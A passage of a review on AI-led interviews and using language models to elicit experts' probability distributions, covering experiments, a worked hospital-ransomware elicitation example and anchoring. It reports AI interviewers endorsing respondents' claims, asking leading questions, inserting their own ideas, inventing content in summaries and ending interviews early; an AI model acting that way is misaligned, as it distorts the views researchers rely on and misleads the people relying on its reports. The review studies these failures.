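*Can AI interview?*, an experiment by Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues with 41 university students, is the most direct comparison of a human with an AI interviewer. It was also the first test of AInterviewer. All the students used the same chat window and answered questions about asking for academic help from the same guide. They knew whether a person or a machine was interviewing them. The model was small enough to run on the researchers' own servers, which kept the transcripts away from commercial providers.

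| Average per interview, unless stated | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Median duration in minutes | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| Seconds to produce the next question | 3 | 39 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

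The AI interviewer collected 65% more text than the human interviewers in about the same time, mainly because it produced questions much faster. The total also depended on the guide's limit of 44 questions. Seven of the 20 AI interviews reached that limit, so a lower one would have reduced the AI's lead. Students wrote longer answers to the human interviewers, but that difference was not statistically significant after Guven and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

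The answers were about equally relevant, but nearly all of them scored the maximum, so this measure could detect only large differences. The result for specificity (how much concrete detail an answer contained) is less conclusive. Its confidence interval runs from 0.71 points in favour of the humans to 0.36 in favour of the AI, so a human advantage of half a point is quite possible.

The AI interviewer also malfunctioned on the first day, repeating questions and once producing long passages unrelated to the interview. Guven and colleagues discarded that day's four AI interviews, kept the four human ones, and revised the system. Excluding the human interviews from that day as well doesn't change their conclusions. Still, a researcher who had relied on the first version in a real study would have lost data.

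Two people conducted all the human interviews. If interviewers differ as much as survey research suggests, another pair might have done noticeably better or worse. The experiment therefore shows only how one small model compared with these two people typing in a chat window, which is not how skilled interviewers usually work.

### Expert ratings of transcripts

Geiecke and Jaravel asked sociology PhD students to rate 20 interviews conducted by GPT-4o on topics such as career choice and climate change. A score of 3 meant as good as an average human expert using the same kind of chat, and 5 meant as good as the best. Two raters graded each transcript. The average score was 2.95, and no transcript got a 5. The raters often disagreed, and the correlation between their grades was 0.41.

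The human expert in this test was imaginary. In a second test, four PhD students or recent graduates conducted real interviews, and eight sociology students graded the transcripts without knowing which format each came from. Graded against what a top expert could have achieved in a text chat, the AI scored 3.9 by voice and 3.2 by text, and the human interviewers scored 3.6 face to face and 2.8 by text.

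There were only 15 to 17 grades per format, with standard errors of about 0.3, so the AI's lead over humans in text chat could easily be chance, as could the lead of its voice interviews over human face-to-face interviews. The only clear gap between AI and human interviewers is between the AI's voice interviews and the humans' text chats, which isn't a fair comparison because the medium differs too. When the raters instead used a top face-to-face interview as the standard, the human face-to-face interviews scored slightly higher than the AI's voice interviews, 3.6 to 3.4.

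Raters reading a transcript can spot a leading question or a missed opportunity to probe, but they can't tell what the respondent would have said to another interviewer. Good ratings are therefore weak evidence that the interviewer didn't influence the answers.

It is also unclear how much an interview gains from letting the model improvise. Geiecke and Jaravel cite an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues that compared follow-up questions tailored by a model with questions that were the same for everyone. Respondents were more satisfied with the tailored questions, but their answers were not richer.

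### 70,000 job applications

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report a much larger experiment at a recruitment firm hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an AI voice interviewer and 13,557 to human recruiters. A third group of applicants could choose between the two. The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide of up to 14 topics and could tailor their follow-up questions. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and the applicant's test scores, then made the hiring decision.

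The firm made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group. That is about ten extra offers per 1,000 applicants, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to sixteen. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected AI interviews to be lower quality.

Unlike most analyses of AI interviewers, this study's analysis included everyone who was randomised, even the 5% who ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI and the 7% whose interviews had technical problems. The AI group did better despite these failures. Since 131 recruiters took part, the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual people, as it could in the student experiment.

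It is harder to say why the offers increased. Recruiters in the human group judged applicants they had interviewed, while those in the AI group judged recordings and transcripts of interviews the AI had conducted. They may have been more lenient toward applicants they hadn't interviewed. Leniency alone would probably have led to weaker hires, but among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to start and to stay a month. In the revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. These results fit well with the explanation that the AI interviews gave recruiters better information.

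Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement to "controlled variance", meaning that the AI was more consistent across interviews but still responded to each applicant. In the 2025 version, 42% of AI interviews covered the required topics with a proper opening and closing, slightly more than the 39% of human interviews that did. Consistency reduces the noise that comes from having many interviewers, but not a bias that the AI applies to everyone. The experiment couldn't detect such a bias because nobody knew the true answers to the interview questions.

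*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, cautions against generalising from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian also took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended. This is unlikely to have affected the main result, because the study followed a preregistered plan and used a simple comparison of offer rates.

### How an off-the-shelf interviewer behaves

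Counting answers or offers doesn't show how the interviewer got them, so Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, classified all 428 turns a voice interviewer took in conversations with 15 students about using AI. They gave an OpenAI voice model an outline and a short prompt to see how it would behave with little preparation.

Only 4.9% of the model's turns were probes for an example or more detail, while 27.1% were bare acknowledgements such as "wow, that's interesting". The true share of probes is somewhat higher, because Zhang and colleagues put turns with several questions in a separate category. The model was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of its turns with a question had more than one, and students often answered the first and forgot the rest.

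Other failures were technical. The model interrupted people because it mistook their pauses for the end of a turn. It was sometimes silent for so long that students wondered whether it was still working, and it ended one session while the student was still engaged.

The model also gave opinions. When one student described how consulting firms might use AI, it praised the examples and added that AI could speed up learning and improve accuracy in some fields, then asked about downsides. Zhang and colleagues distinguish praising someone's contribution, which can encourage them to say more, from endorsing a claim the person hasn't settled on. Endorsing such a claim would break the rules for a human survey interviewer. The students didn't complain that these comments disrupted the interview, though one thought the model had added its own bias.

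For expert elicitation, the missing probes are at least as worrying as the opinions. A model that compliments an expert's range instead of challenging it would do nothing to reduce overconfidence.

This behavior comes from one 2025 voice model with a minimal prompt. *AI Conversational Interviewing* cites several small studies in which AI interviewers closely followed the rules of good interviewing, so careful design probably helps a great deal. But even an explicit rule in the prompt didn't stop the voice model from asking several questions at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a second process check each question before the model speaks it. That takes time, so they propose running the check while the respondent is still talking.

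### A company interviewing people about its own product

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run some of the largest AI-led interview studies. In a first test, Anthropic (2025) used Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work. The company's researchers set the goals and edited the interview plan that Claude drafted. Claude then conducted interviews of 10 to 15 minutes and helped analyse the transcripts. The sample included 125 scientists, but the interviews did not ask them to estimate anything.

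For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed. In one week in December 2025, Claude interviewed 80,508 people from 159 countries in 70 languages. Claude also sorted their answers into categories.

Anthropic used an AI to interview people about AI, the kind of product it makes. Some respondents may have been polite about AI because they were talking to one. The volunteers already used Claude, so they probably liked AI more than the general public does. Anthropic also has a stake in the answers, which it says help shape how it builds Claude. In the first test, the interviewer's instructions included the researchers' hypotheses about each group of respondents, and an interviewer who knows the hypothesis may probe harder for answers that support it.

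Respondents did criticise AI in this format. In the larger study, 27% worried about unreliable output and 22% about jobs and the economy, and 19% said that AI had not delivered what they hoped for. But the format could still have made criticism less common or milder. Anthropic could measure this by randomly assigning some respondents to a human interviewer or to another company's model.

The follow-up questions also affected the published percentages. Many people began by saying that they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what that would make possible, some said that they wanted more time with their families. Anthropic presents this as the hope behind the first answer. It may well be, but the follow-up also invites a more personal answer than the earlier question. A later section looks at how probing can change opinions. Because each person went into a single category for what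 they most wanted, an interview without that follow-up would have produced a different ranking.

### Who refuses, who finishes and who is satisfied

People who complete an AI interview usually rate it well. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) had a customised version of ChatGPT interview software professionals and students in Brazil. Of the 66 who sent in their results, 91% felt comfortable. Nineteen had at least ten years' experience, which makes this group closer to an expert panel than most. Yet 38% leaned towards a human interviewer and 20% towards an AI, with the rest in the middle. More than a quarter complained of generic questions, and about as many complained of a lack of depth.

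Such figures leave out people who quit partway, and Gheyi and colleagues don't know how many did in their study. In the telephone survey, 86% of those who completed the main round called the experience neutral or positive, but more people hung up or quit than completed it.

*AI Conversational Interviewing* also lost many respondents. In the autumn of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to be interviewed about migration by voice, by text or by whichever of the two they chose. The analysis could include only 571 of them. About a quarter were lost because the study relied on people typing in an identification number by hand, and others quit early, especially when they had to use voice. Those who remained found the AI interview more engaging than the standard questionnaire that followed it, and most felt that it captured their views better. But many said they would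 prefer the questionnaire next time. Typing long answers is tiring, and in text interviews the answers got shorter after about ten exchanges.

The job applicants seemed keener, as 78% picked the AI when given a choice. However, if they didn't choose within a certain time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Some may have chosen the AI because it was already on the line. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's own university, mentions convenience and the hope of a fairer, more standardised interview as likely reasons. Applicants with lower language and analytical scores were more likely to choose the AI.

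When the firm assigned interviewers at random, applicants were about equally satisfied with humans and AI. They found the AI less natural, but they reported gender discrimination less often after an AI interview (3.3%) than after a human one (6.0%). Only 14% of those invited to the satisfaction survey completed it, so both discrimination figures come from a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of the sample.

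Survey researchers can replace a respondent who refuses to talk to a machine, but an expert panel may have only five or ten members, so losing one this way could change the group's estimate.

### Are people more candid with a machine?

There are good reasons to expect people to be more open with an AI interviewer than with a human. Tirumala and colleagues cite years of research suggesting that people disclose more about sensitive topics in automated surveys than to a human interviewer. Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and several of those who preferred the AI said it was because it didn't judge them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, five of the 15 students felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or evaluating them. One participant, who spoke English as a second language, liked that the model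 never seemed confused.

But most of the older research tested recorded questions and on-screen forms, which had no personality for people to impress. An AI interviewer thanks people, remembers what they said and responds with apparent interest, which are some of the behaviors that make people care what a human interviewer thinks. Tirumala and colleagues describe a study by Rhim and colleagues in which a more conversational chatbot led people to disclose more about themselves but also slightly increased social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

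Making an AI interviewer more human-like may therefore bring back some of the problem that automation was meant to solve. The increase in that study was small, so it doesn't show that a friendly chatbot is as bad as a human in this respect. It does suggest that designers should match the level of friendliness to the questions. For example, a plain manner may work better in an interview about drug use, while some warmth may help when the topic is someone's career.

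Interviewees can feel comfortable and still not tell the truth. One student in Zhang and colleagues' study said of the interview, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers." Without a human listener, there was less to fear but also less reason to make an effort. The skipped questions in the student experiment may have a similar cause. Refusing a machine is easy, so researchers lose some answers, although a few of those might have been evasive if a person had asked.

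Candour also depends on who will read the transcript. The job applicants knew that a human recruiter would review their interviews, so they had reason to make a good impression on the AI. Experts on a panel are in a similar position if colleagues or a client will see their reasoning. An AI interviewer might make it easier for them to admit ignorance, but not if their names will appear next to their answers.

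### Why more text is not proof of better answers

AI interviewers reliably get people to write a lot. In one of Geiecke and Jaravel's studies, 466 Americans discussed what gave their lives meaning, and those interviewed by the AI wrote 142% more words than those who filled in open text boxes. Researchers often treat word counts as a sign of quality because they are easy to measure. But an answer is valid if it reflects what the person really thinks, knows or has done, and length is at best an indirect sign of that.

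Much of the length of people's answers comes from the format. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, voice interviews averaged 609 words and text interviews 300, on the same topic and with similar people, but this doesn't mean the speakers held twice as many opinions. Guven and colleagues warn that long answers can be merely verbose and that a short phrase can mean a great deal in context. They also held their interviews on campus, partly because online participants increasingly use chatbots to write their answers. An online study that rewards length could therefore collect answers written by another language model.

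Additional questions can also do harm. Each one gives the interviewer another chance to suggest an answer, endorse a claim or tire the respondent. If a model asks 31 questions where a person would ask 14, and each has the same small risk of leading the respondent, the AI interview will contain more than twice as many leading questions on average, even though its longer transcript would look richer.

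Better tests compare what people say with evidence from outside the interview. According to Geiecke and Jaravel, Chopra and Haaland found that what people told an AI interviewer about investing in shares predicted the choices they made in a survey eight months later. This is encouraging, because casual remarks made to please a chatbot shouldn't predict much. Anthropic's first test had a less clear result. In its interviews, 65% of professionals described AI's main role in their work as collaborating with them, and 35% as doing tasks for them. The company's records of actual Claude conversations showed an almost even split, 47% to 49%. Anthropic points out that the two groups of people were different and may have used different products, so this doesn't prove that the answers were wrong. But the usage records gave a reason to question the answers, and a longer interview wouldn't have settled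 whether they were right.

In expert elicitation, organisers can test experts' accuracy by asking calibration questions and scoring the answers. None of the comparisons between AI and human interviewers described here did so, because they dealt with experiences, opinions and job applications. They show that a model can keep people talking and cover an interview guide about as well as a typical human interviewer with modest training. They don't show whether experts give more accurate probabilities to a model than to a person, and an expert can write at length about a range that is still too narrow.

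## Turning an expert's knowledge into a probability distribution

Eliciting a probability distribution is harder than collecting an opinion because the expert has to give several numbers that fit together. Suppose a health authority wants to know how long a hospital would take to restore service after a ransomware attack. A language model interviews a consultant who has helped several hospitals recover. The consultant and her numbers are invented, but the numerical questions follow the order O'Hagan used in his SHELF workshop.

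### Defining the quantity

"Days to restore service" could mean several things. The emergency department might reopen within a week while the laboratory is still working on paper a month later. The count could start when the criminals break in or when staff notice. The interviewer and the consultant therefore agree to define it as the number of days from the discovery of the attack until the emergency department, the operating theatres and the patient records system are all working normally.

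A model can help by asking what the consultant takes "restored" to mean and pointing out the ambiguities. But it can also accidentally redefine the quantity later. If it asks how long until the hospital is "back on its feet", she may think only of the emergency department, and her answer will describe a different event from her other answers. The numbers could still be consistent with each other, so no arithmetic check would reveal the problem. As a precaution, the program can insert the agreed definition word for word into every numerical question instead of letting the model paraphrase it.

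The definition must also specify whether the question is about one hospital or hospitals in general. Murray and colleagues make a similar distinction in their work on AI risk, where the experts' ranges express uncertainty about a parameter rather than natural variation in it. The consultant might be fairly sure that recoveries average about 17 days and still have little idea how long the next one will take. If a model adds "typically" to a question about the next attack, she may give a range for the average instead, which will probably be too narrow.

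### Evidence before numbers

Before asking for any number, the interviewer asks the consultant what relevant knowledge she has. She describes three past recoveries, the state of this hospital's backups and its dependence on an outside supplier for patient records. The interviewer then asks for counter-evidence, meaning anything that could make this recovery much faster or slower than the ones she has seen.

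A model can compare her later answers with this list. If one of the three recoveries took ten weeks and she gives 60 days as her upper bound, the model can ask why this hospital couldn't take as long. She may have a good reason, such as better backups, and the record will then include it.

The model can fail by skipping a consideration. For example, it may never ask whether the attackers could also destroy the backups, and the expert may not think of it herself. Someone checking the transcript could easily miss this, because nothing in it would show that a question was missing. The model can also suggest a reason to the expert. If it asks "Would good backups shorten the recovery?", she will probably agree, and the summary will list backups among her reasons even if she had given them no weight.

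Human facilitators also supply information, often on purpose. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, a review of 41 publications on clinical trials, describes a disagreement about giving experts a dossier of evidence beforehand. Some researchers worry that experts will treat the elicitation as a test of whether they match the dossier. The reviewers still favour training and dossiers, because otherwise experts rely only on the evidence they already know. The same argument would justify letting a model mention considerations, provided that it asks an open question first and the record shows which ones came from the model.

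### Bounds, then the median, then the quartiles

The consultant gives 1 day and 60 days as her plausible bounds. She would be very surprised by a value outside them, though one is possible. The interviewer asks for the bounds first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it when they think about extremes, an effect called anchoring. Imagining a very fast and a very slow recovery makes her consider different circumstances before she gives a best guess.

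Next, the interviewer asks her for a number of days such that the recovery is equally likely to take more or less time. She says 12, which is her median. To get the lower quartile, the interviewer asks her to suppose that the recovery took less than 12 days and to divide that range into two equally likely parts. She divides it at 7. She then divides the range above 12 at 21, which is her upper quartile. She should now think the recovery is about equally likely to take less than 7 days, 7 to 12, 12 to 21, or more than 21. If she would much rather bet on one of these outcomes than another, at least one number needs to change.

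Many experts have never heard of a quartile. Unlike a printed form, a model can explain the idea as often as they need, with examples from their own field. But an explanation can also mislead them. If the model describes the upper quartile as "a realistic worst case", the consultant might say 45 days, and the program would then record a one in four chance of an outage longer than that.

Some answers are incoherent, meaning that no probability distribution could fit them all. Simple code can detect an obvious case, such as a median of 12 days with a lower quartile of 14. A conflict is harder to detect when part of it comes up in conversation. After giving 21 days as her upper quartile, the consultant might remark that there is "a one in three chance this drags on past a month". Her quartile puts the chance of more than 21 days at only one in four, so the chance of more than 30 can't be one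 in three. A fixed form would miss the remark, but a language model could detect the conflict and ask her which figure she wants to change. The model shouldn't drop the remark or adjust the quartile without asking, because the final numbers would then be coherent but might not be what she believes.

The main alternative to asking for quantiles is the roulette method, in which the expert places chips in a row of bins to build a rough histogram. The clinical trials review reports that researchers value the method for being intuitive, but that it is more sensitive to the facilitator's choices, such as the range and the number of bins. For instance, if the last bin ended at 30 days, the consultant could not assign any probability to a longer outage. This sensitivity is a reason to prefer quantiles when the interviewer is a model and nobody has measured how it makes such choices.

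### Fitting a curve

The consultant has given a median and two quartiles, but the health authority may need other figures, such as the chance of an outage longer than a month. The analyst gets these by fitting a curve. A lognormal distribution is a reasonable choice for a duration, because it never goes below zero and has a long tail of slow recoveries. If a quantity is lognormal, its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. The distribution depends on two numbers, the median m and a measure of spread, σ (sigma):

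quantile at p = m × exp(σ × z)

Here z is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution. It is −0.674 for the lower quartile, 0.674 for the upper quartile, and −1.645 and 1.645 for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

The median gives m = 12. The lower quartile implies σ = ln(12/7)/0.674, or 0.80, and the upper quartile implies σ = ln(21/12)/0.674, or 0.83. These values are close, which suggests that a lognormal distribution fits her answers. Their average is about 0.81, which puts the 5% quantile at 12 × exp(−1.645 × 0.81), or about 3 days, and the 95% quantile at about 46 days. This calculation did not use her bounds, so they serve as a check. The distribution gives a probability of about 2.4% to more than 60 days and 0.1% to less than one day, which is consistent with her being very surprised by either.

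The consultant never gave the figure of 46 days, which depends partly on the choice of curve. A gamma distribution, another common choice for durations, can match the same two quartiles with a median of about 13 days. Its 95% quantile is only about 38 days, and its probability of more than 60 days is 0.5%, about a fifth of the lognormal figure. Her three answers don't clearly favour either curve.

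Human analysts don't handle this choice especially well either. The clinical trials review found that very few publications explained how they had fitted their curves, and only one reported comparing several. In some, the analysts apparently kept a badly fitting curve because it was mathematically convenient. A language model that picked a curve without saying so would repeat the same fault. The organisers would do better to choose the candidate curves in advance and fit them with ordinary code, which gives the same result every time.

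### Reading the curve back

The interviewer now tells the consultant that her answers imply a 5% chance that the recovery takes less than about 3 days and a 5% chance that it takes more than about 46. It asks whether either figure seems wrong. Suppose she thinks again about the outside supplier and raises her upper quartile from 21 days to 25. With the same fitting rule, σ rises to 0.94 and the 95% quantile rises to about 57 days.

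Changing one answer by four days therefore moved the 95% quantile by eleven days. An interviewer who nudged the quartile by that much would have had the same effect. Because a hospital most needs to prepare for the slow recoveries, a shift that looks harmless in the transcript can matter a great deal to its decision.

Reading back the result works only if the expert actually considers it. A leading question like "This captures your view nicely, would you agree?" makes it easy to say yes. A better check is to ask for a new probability before revealing what the curve implies. Under the original curve, the chance of more than 30 days is about 13%. If the consultant independently says 10 or 15%, the curve represents her fairly well. If she says 30%, it doesn't, and she may need to revise her quartiles. The clinical trials review describes elicitations in which experts watched the distribution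 change on a graph as they revised it, sometimes several times, until they felt it captured their beliefs. A program can easily repeat this process.

### When the expert answers in words

Experts often don't answer in numbers. The consultant might say "probably a couple of weeks, but these things can drag on". A language model can easily turn that into a distribution, but many distributions fit the same words.

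Huang (2025), in *LLM-Prior*, tried this conversion with a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 and a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. The model had to reply with the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has an average of a/(a + b) and narrows as a + b grows. Updating it adds 1 to a for each observed head and 1 to b for each tail.

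In one description, the speaker called the coin strongly biased towards heads and was "very certain" that it usually landed that way. Gemini answered Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90%. Huang considers this an accurate reflection of the stated belief, and it is a reasonable one, but the speaker never said how often the coin lands heads. The table compares Gemini's answer with two other readings of the description.

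| Reading of the same words | Distribution | Average chance of heads | 90% credible interval | Average after 5 heads in 10 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answer | Beta(18, 2) | 90% | 77 to 98% | 77% |
| Sure of the direction, unsure of the size | Beta(9, 3) | 75% | 53 to 92% | 64% |
| Sure of the size as well | Beta(90, 10) | 90% | 85 to 94% | 86% |

The second reading gives a 97% probability that heads is more likely than tails, so it too describes someone very certain that the coin favours heads. The choice of reading matters because the same ten tosses lead to estimates between 64% and 86% across the three readings (last column).

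Gemini's choice of Beta(5, 5) for a speaker who was "quite confident" that the coin was fair is harder to defend. This distribution gives a 53% probability that the true chance of heads lies outside 40–60%, which most people who are quite confident that a coin is fair would probably reject if they saw it. Huang describes the distribution as showing "a moderate degree of confidence", equivalent to having already seen four heads and four tails. A speaker could easily tell whether that description was right.

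Huang wrote the descriptions, and no expert checked the resulting distributions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can produce valid and sensible distributions from words, but not that they match what a particular person believes. If the expert doesn't check a distribution, its spread is the model's choice. Huang also found that repeated requests with the same prompt gave slightly different answers, and suggests letting the model ask clarifying questions before it settles on a distribution, which would turn the conversion back into an interview. In the hospital example, when the expert says "these things can drag on", the model should ask about the upper quartile rather than guess it.

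The model's guess at the range may also be too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) had models produce distributions from their own knowledge and found their credible intervals severely overconfident. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or calibration. A statistical correction applied afterwards did help. The study tested the models' own estimates, and a model might do better at representing someone else's beliefs. Still, if the consultant gives only a best guess and the model fills in the range, the result may combine her estimate with the model's overconfidence.

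Some researchers deliberately combine human and model knowledge. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) use a language model to produce the starting distributions for statistical models that make predictions, for instance in healthcare. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, experts can improve these distributions by adding what they know in ordinary language. This may well produce better predictions, but the output mixes the expert's knowledge with the model's, so an analyst shouldn't report it as the expert's judgement. The workshop's participants cautioned that researchers had tested the method on well-structured tasks, and that questions about AI risk may be much more ambiguous.

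### Interviews about software requirements

Several groups have used language models to interview people for specialised knowledge, though not for probabilities. The most detailed tests are in software development, because developers routinely interview clients to find out what a new program must do. When the clients are scripted, researchers can also compare what the interviewer found out with a list of what the client wanted.

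Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, had GPT-4o conduct 33 interviews with participants, mostly computer science students, who played the owner of a hair salon or the manager of three ski resorts. Each participant first read a description of the business. The researchers had listed 8 requirements from the salon description and 12 from the resort description. They gave the model either a three-sentence prompt or a long one with detailed interview guidelines.

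The model uncovered requirements better with the short prompt, fully eliciting 61% of them and partly eliciting another 13%. Student raters saw about as many common mistakes in these interviews as raters had seen in 18 earlier interviews by trained students. That comparison is weak, because the two sets of interviews came from separate studies with different raters, and the human interviewers were not professionals. Korn and colleagues also don't report what share of the requirements a human interviewer would have found.

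The finding most relevant to expert elicitation is that the model sometimes introduced ideas the client hadn't mentioned. It did so in 15% of its questions with the short prompt and 10% with the long one. For example, it asked a salon owner whether the software should include appointment reminders, loyalty programmes or feedback collection. Korn and colleagues observed that such suggestions sometimes influenced the direction of the conversation. When a participant playing a client wasn't sure how a customer would make a booking and asked for help, the model described the whole process itself.

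A software client may welcome this help because a good idea is useful whoever has it. But an analyst asking why the consultant expects a 21-day outage needs to know which reasons are the consultant's own. A prompt that makes a model good at extracting requirements could therefore make it worse at eliciting beliefs. Korn and colleagues suggest that the long prompt's more general questions may suit requirements interviews better, because such questions reduce the interviewer's influence on the answers.

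The model also readily ended interviews when participants seemed short of time or interest, sometimes without giving the closing summary. In an expert elicitation, this would mean skipping the read-back with the busiest experts.

Results were worse in a tougher test, *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in which seven models interviewed a simulated client, played by GPT-5.1, about 101 websites. The best model uncovered 32% of the requirements that the client's opening request had left out. The models did moderately well on what the site should contain and how it should work, but found almost nothing about how it should look. Prompting them to reason step by step shortened the interviews but didn't reliably help them uncover more.

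This is consistent with the 61% in the student interviews, because Jin and colleagues left out the requirements the client had volunteered, which are the easiest to collect. It suggests models are better at recording what someone offers than at working out what is missing. The simulated client behaved much like real clients in a check against 33 recorded interviews, but a person might volunteer more or lose patience sooner. It is also unclear how far the result applies to the strongest models of late 2026.

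### An interview with a note-taker and a checker

In the student interviews, a single model did everything. In *From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents*, Roudiere and Lento divide the work among three copies of a small Google model, Gemma 3. One asks the questions. Another updates a written report after every answer. The third scores the report against a list of requirements and tells the first what to ask about next. Roudiere and Lento tested the system on 12 colleagues at their French consulting firm who had to write reports about their projects.

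Sessions averaged 94 minutes, whereas staff had previously needed four to five hours to write a report by hand. Most of the participants' complaints concerned repetitive questions, waiting times and invented content in the draft, which they had to find and correct. Questions were repeated because the checker kept sending the interviewer back to any requirement that an answer didn't satisfy, even when the person had nothing to add. In the section on the work they had done, seven of the 12 participants locked the text to force the system to move on.

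In expert elicitation, that kind of persistence could do worse than waste time. A consultant who has no view on how attackers choose their targets should be able to say so. If the interviewer keeps asking until she gives an answer, she may make one up, and the report will overstate what she knows.

Roudiere and Lento report that the system's documents scored 6.84 out of 10 on average, above the 6.47 for older reports that a senior colleague had rated as high quality. But the judge was Gemma 3, the same model that had written the new documents and checked them against the requirements, and it may give higher scores to text in its own style. Its scores for the older reports followed the senior colleague's ratings, which is some evidence that they are reliable. But Gemma 3 had written none of those reports, so this doesn't test whether it overrates its own writing. A blind rating by the same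 colleague would have been more convincing.

They also describe a study by Kuks and colleagues in which a chatbot based on ChatGPT-5 interviewed experts for a company's knowledge database. The experts rated the conversations positively, but the summaries had gaps and occasionally contained invented material. Even when an interview goes well, experts should therefore check the written summary as carefully as they check a fitted curve.

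### Questions that the model doesn't think to ask

Most of these systems depend on someone knowing in advance which topics matter. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025) compared questions written by Perplexity AI, a commercial search chatbot, with questions written by a person. Both sets were meant to help a small company decide whether to bid for a research grant or contract.

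The two sets of questions were broadly comparable, but a model-written question about potential partners missed what Kovalerchuk and Fegley call "a crucial dimension" that an expert would naturally include. The sets also differed in emphasis. The human list began with the company's history with the official who would oversee the project and whether the company would want to work with that person again. None of the model's seven general headings, which included feasibility, finances and compliance, was about this relationship. A model trained on public text can produce the questions that any guide to grant writing would contain, but it is less likely to produce questions about things that people in the business know and seldom write down, which are often the reason for consulting an expert.

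Perplexity also generated a rule for combining the answers: bid if at least six of the seven general answers are yes. This rule gives the wrong decision in two cases from Kovalerchuk and Fegley's worked example. The expert would refuse to bid if only the project's fit with the funder's aims was missing, even though the other six answers were yes, and would bid in another case with only four yes answers. Like Beta(18, 2), the rule is a sensible guess about how someone might think, which only the expert can confirm or reject.

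This was one comparison, by two researchers who knew which questions came from the model, so it can't show how often models miss important factors. Even so, it suggests two easy precautions. The interviewer can end its questions about evidence by asking "What should I have asked you about?", and a human specialist can review the interview guide before the first session.

### Has an AI facilitator elicited probabilities from experts?

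A literature search found no published trial in which a language model interviewed human experts and elicited probability distributions from them, but the search was not exhaustive.

*Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, by Van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach, describes "AI-led interviews" in which ChatGPT answered the questions in place of an expert. The study used interviews with either two people or ChatGPT about a role-playing game. Either a person or AI then turned the results into an ontology, a formal map of a subject's concepts and how they relate. The ontologies built by AI missed much of the information and captured less than those built by a person. A journal rejected the paper, and reviewers objected to the tiny sample and to comparisons between ontologies made in very different ways. The study is therefore weak evidence even about structuring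 knowledge, and it provides no evidence about how a model affects the people it interviews.

In the AI risk study by Murray and colleagues, language models served only as additional estimators. In *An Experimental Study of LLM-Facilitated Group Decision Making* (2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues randomly assigned some groups to a human facilitator and others to GPT-4o, with 1,475 participants in all. But the groups chose a city for an imaginary sporting event and did not estimate an uncertain quantity.

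Cost may explain the gap. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, note that some elicitation software works without a human facilitator, but that testing these tools properly requires recruiting high-level experts to carry out complex tasks with unfamiliar systems. A language model reduces the cost of each interview, but experts remain hard to recruit.

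## Numbers supplied by the interviewer and the anchoring they cause

An interviewer can cause anchoring by mentioning a number before the respondent answers, because the answer tends to end up near that number. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe the best-known demonstration in *Anchoring effect*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a number, 10 or 65, that had supposedly come from a wheel of fortune. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. People who saw 10 answered 25% on average, and people who saw 65 answered 45%.

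*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, reports an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The average remains large after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

### Measuring the pull

The usual measure is the anchoring index, which the psychologists Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in 1995. Researchers randomly assign people to a high or a low anchor and calculate:

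index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the answers are as far apart as the anchors. The wheel of fortune experiment gives (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36, using averages instead of medians.

Suppose an interviewer asks experts how many days a hospital would need to recover from a cyber attack. Half of them first hear the number 5 and the other half hear 50, and their median answers are 9 and 18 days, respectively. The anchoring index is the difference between the medians divided by the difference between the anchors, which is 9/45, or 0.20.

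For a quantity that could plausibly be ten times larger or smaller, ratios are often more informative than differences. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, therefore uses a logarithmic form of the index:

log index = ln(18/9) / ln(50/5) = ln 2 / ln 10 ≈ 0.30

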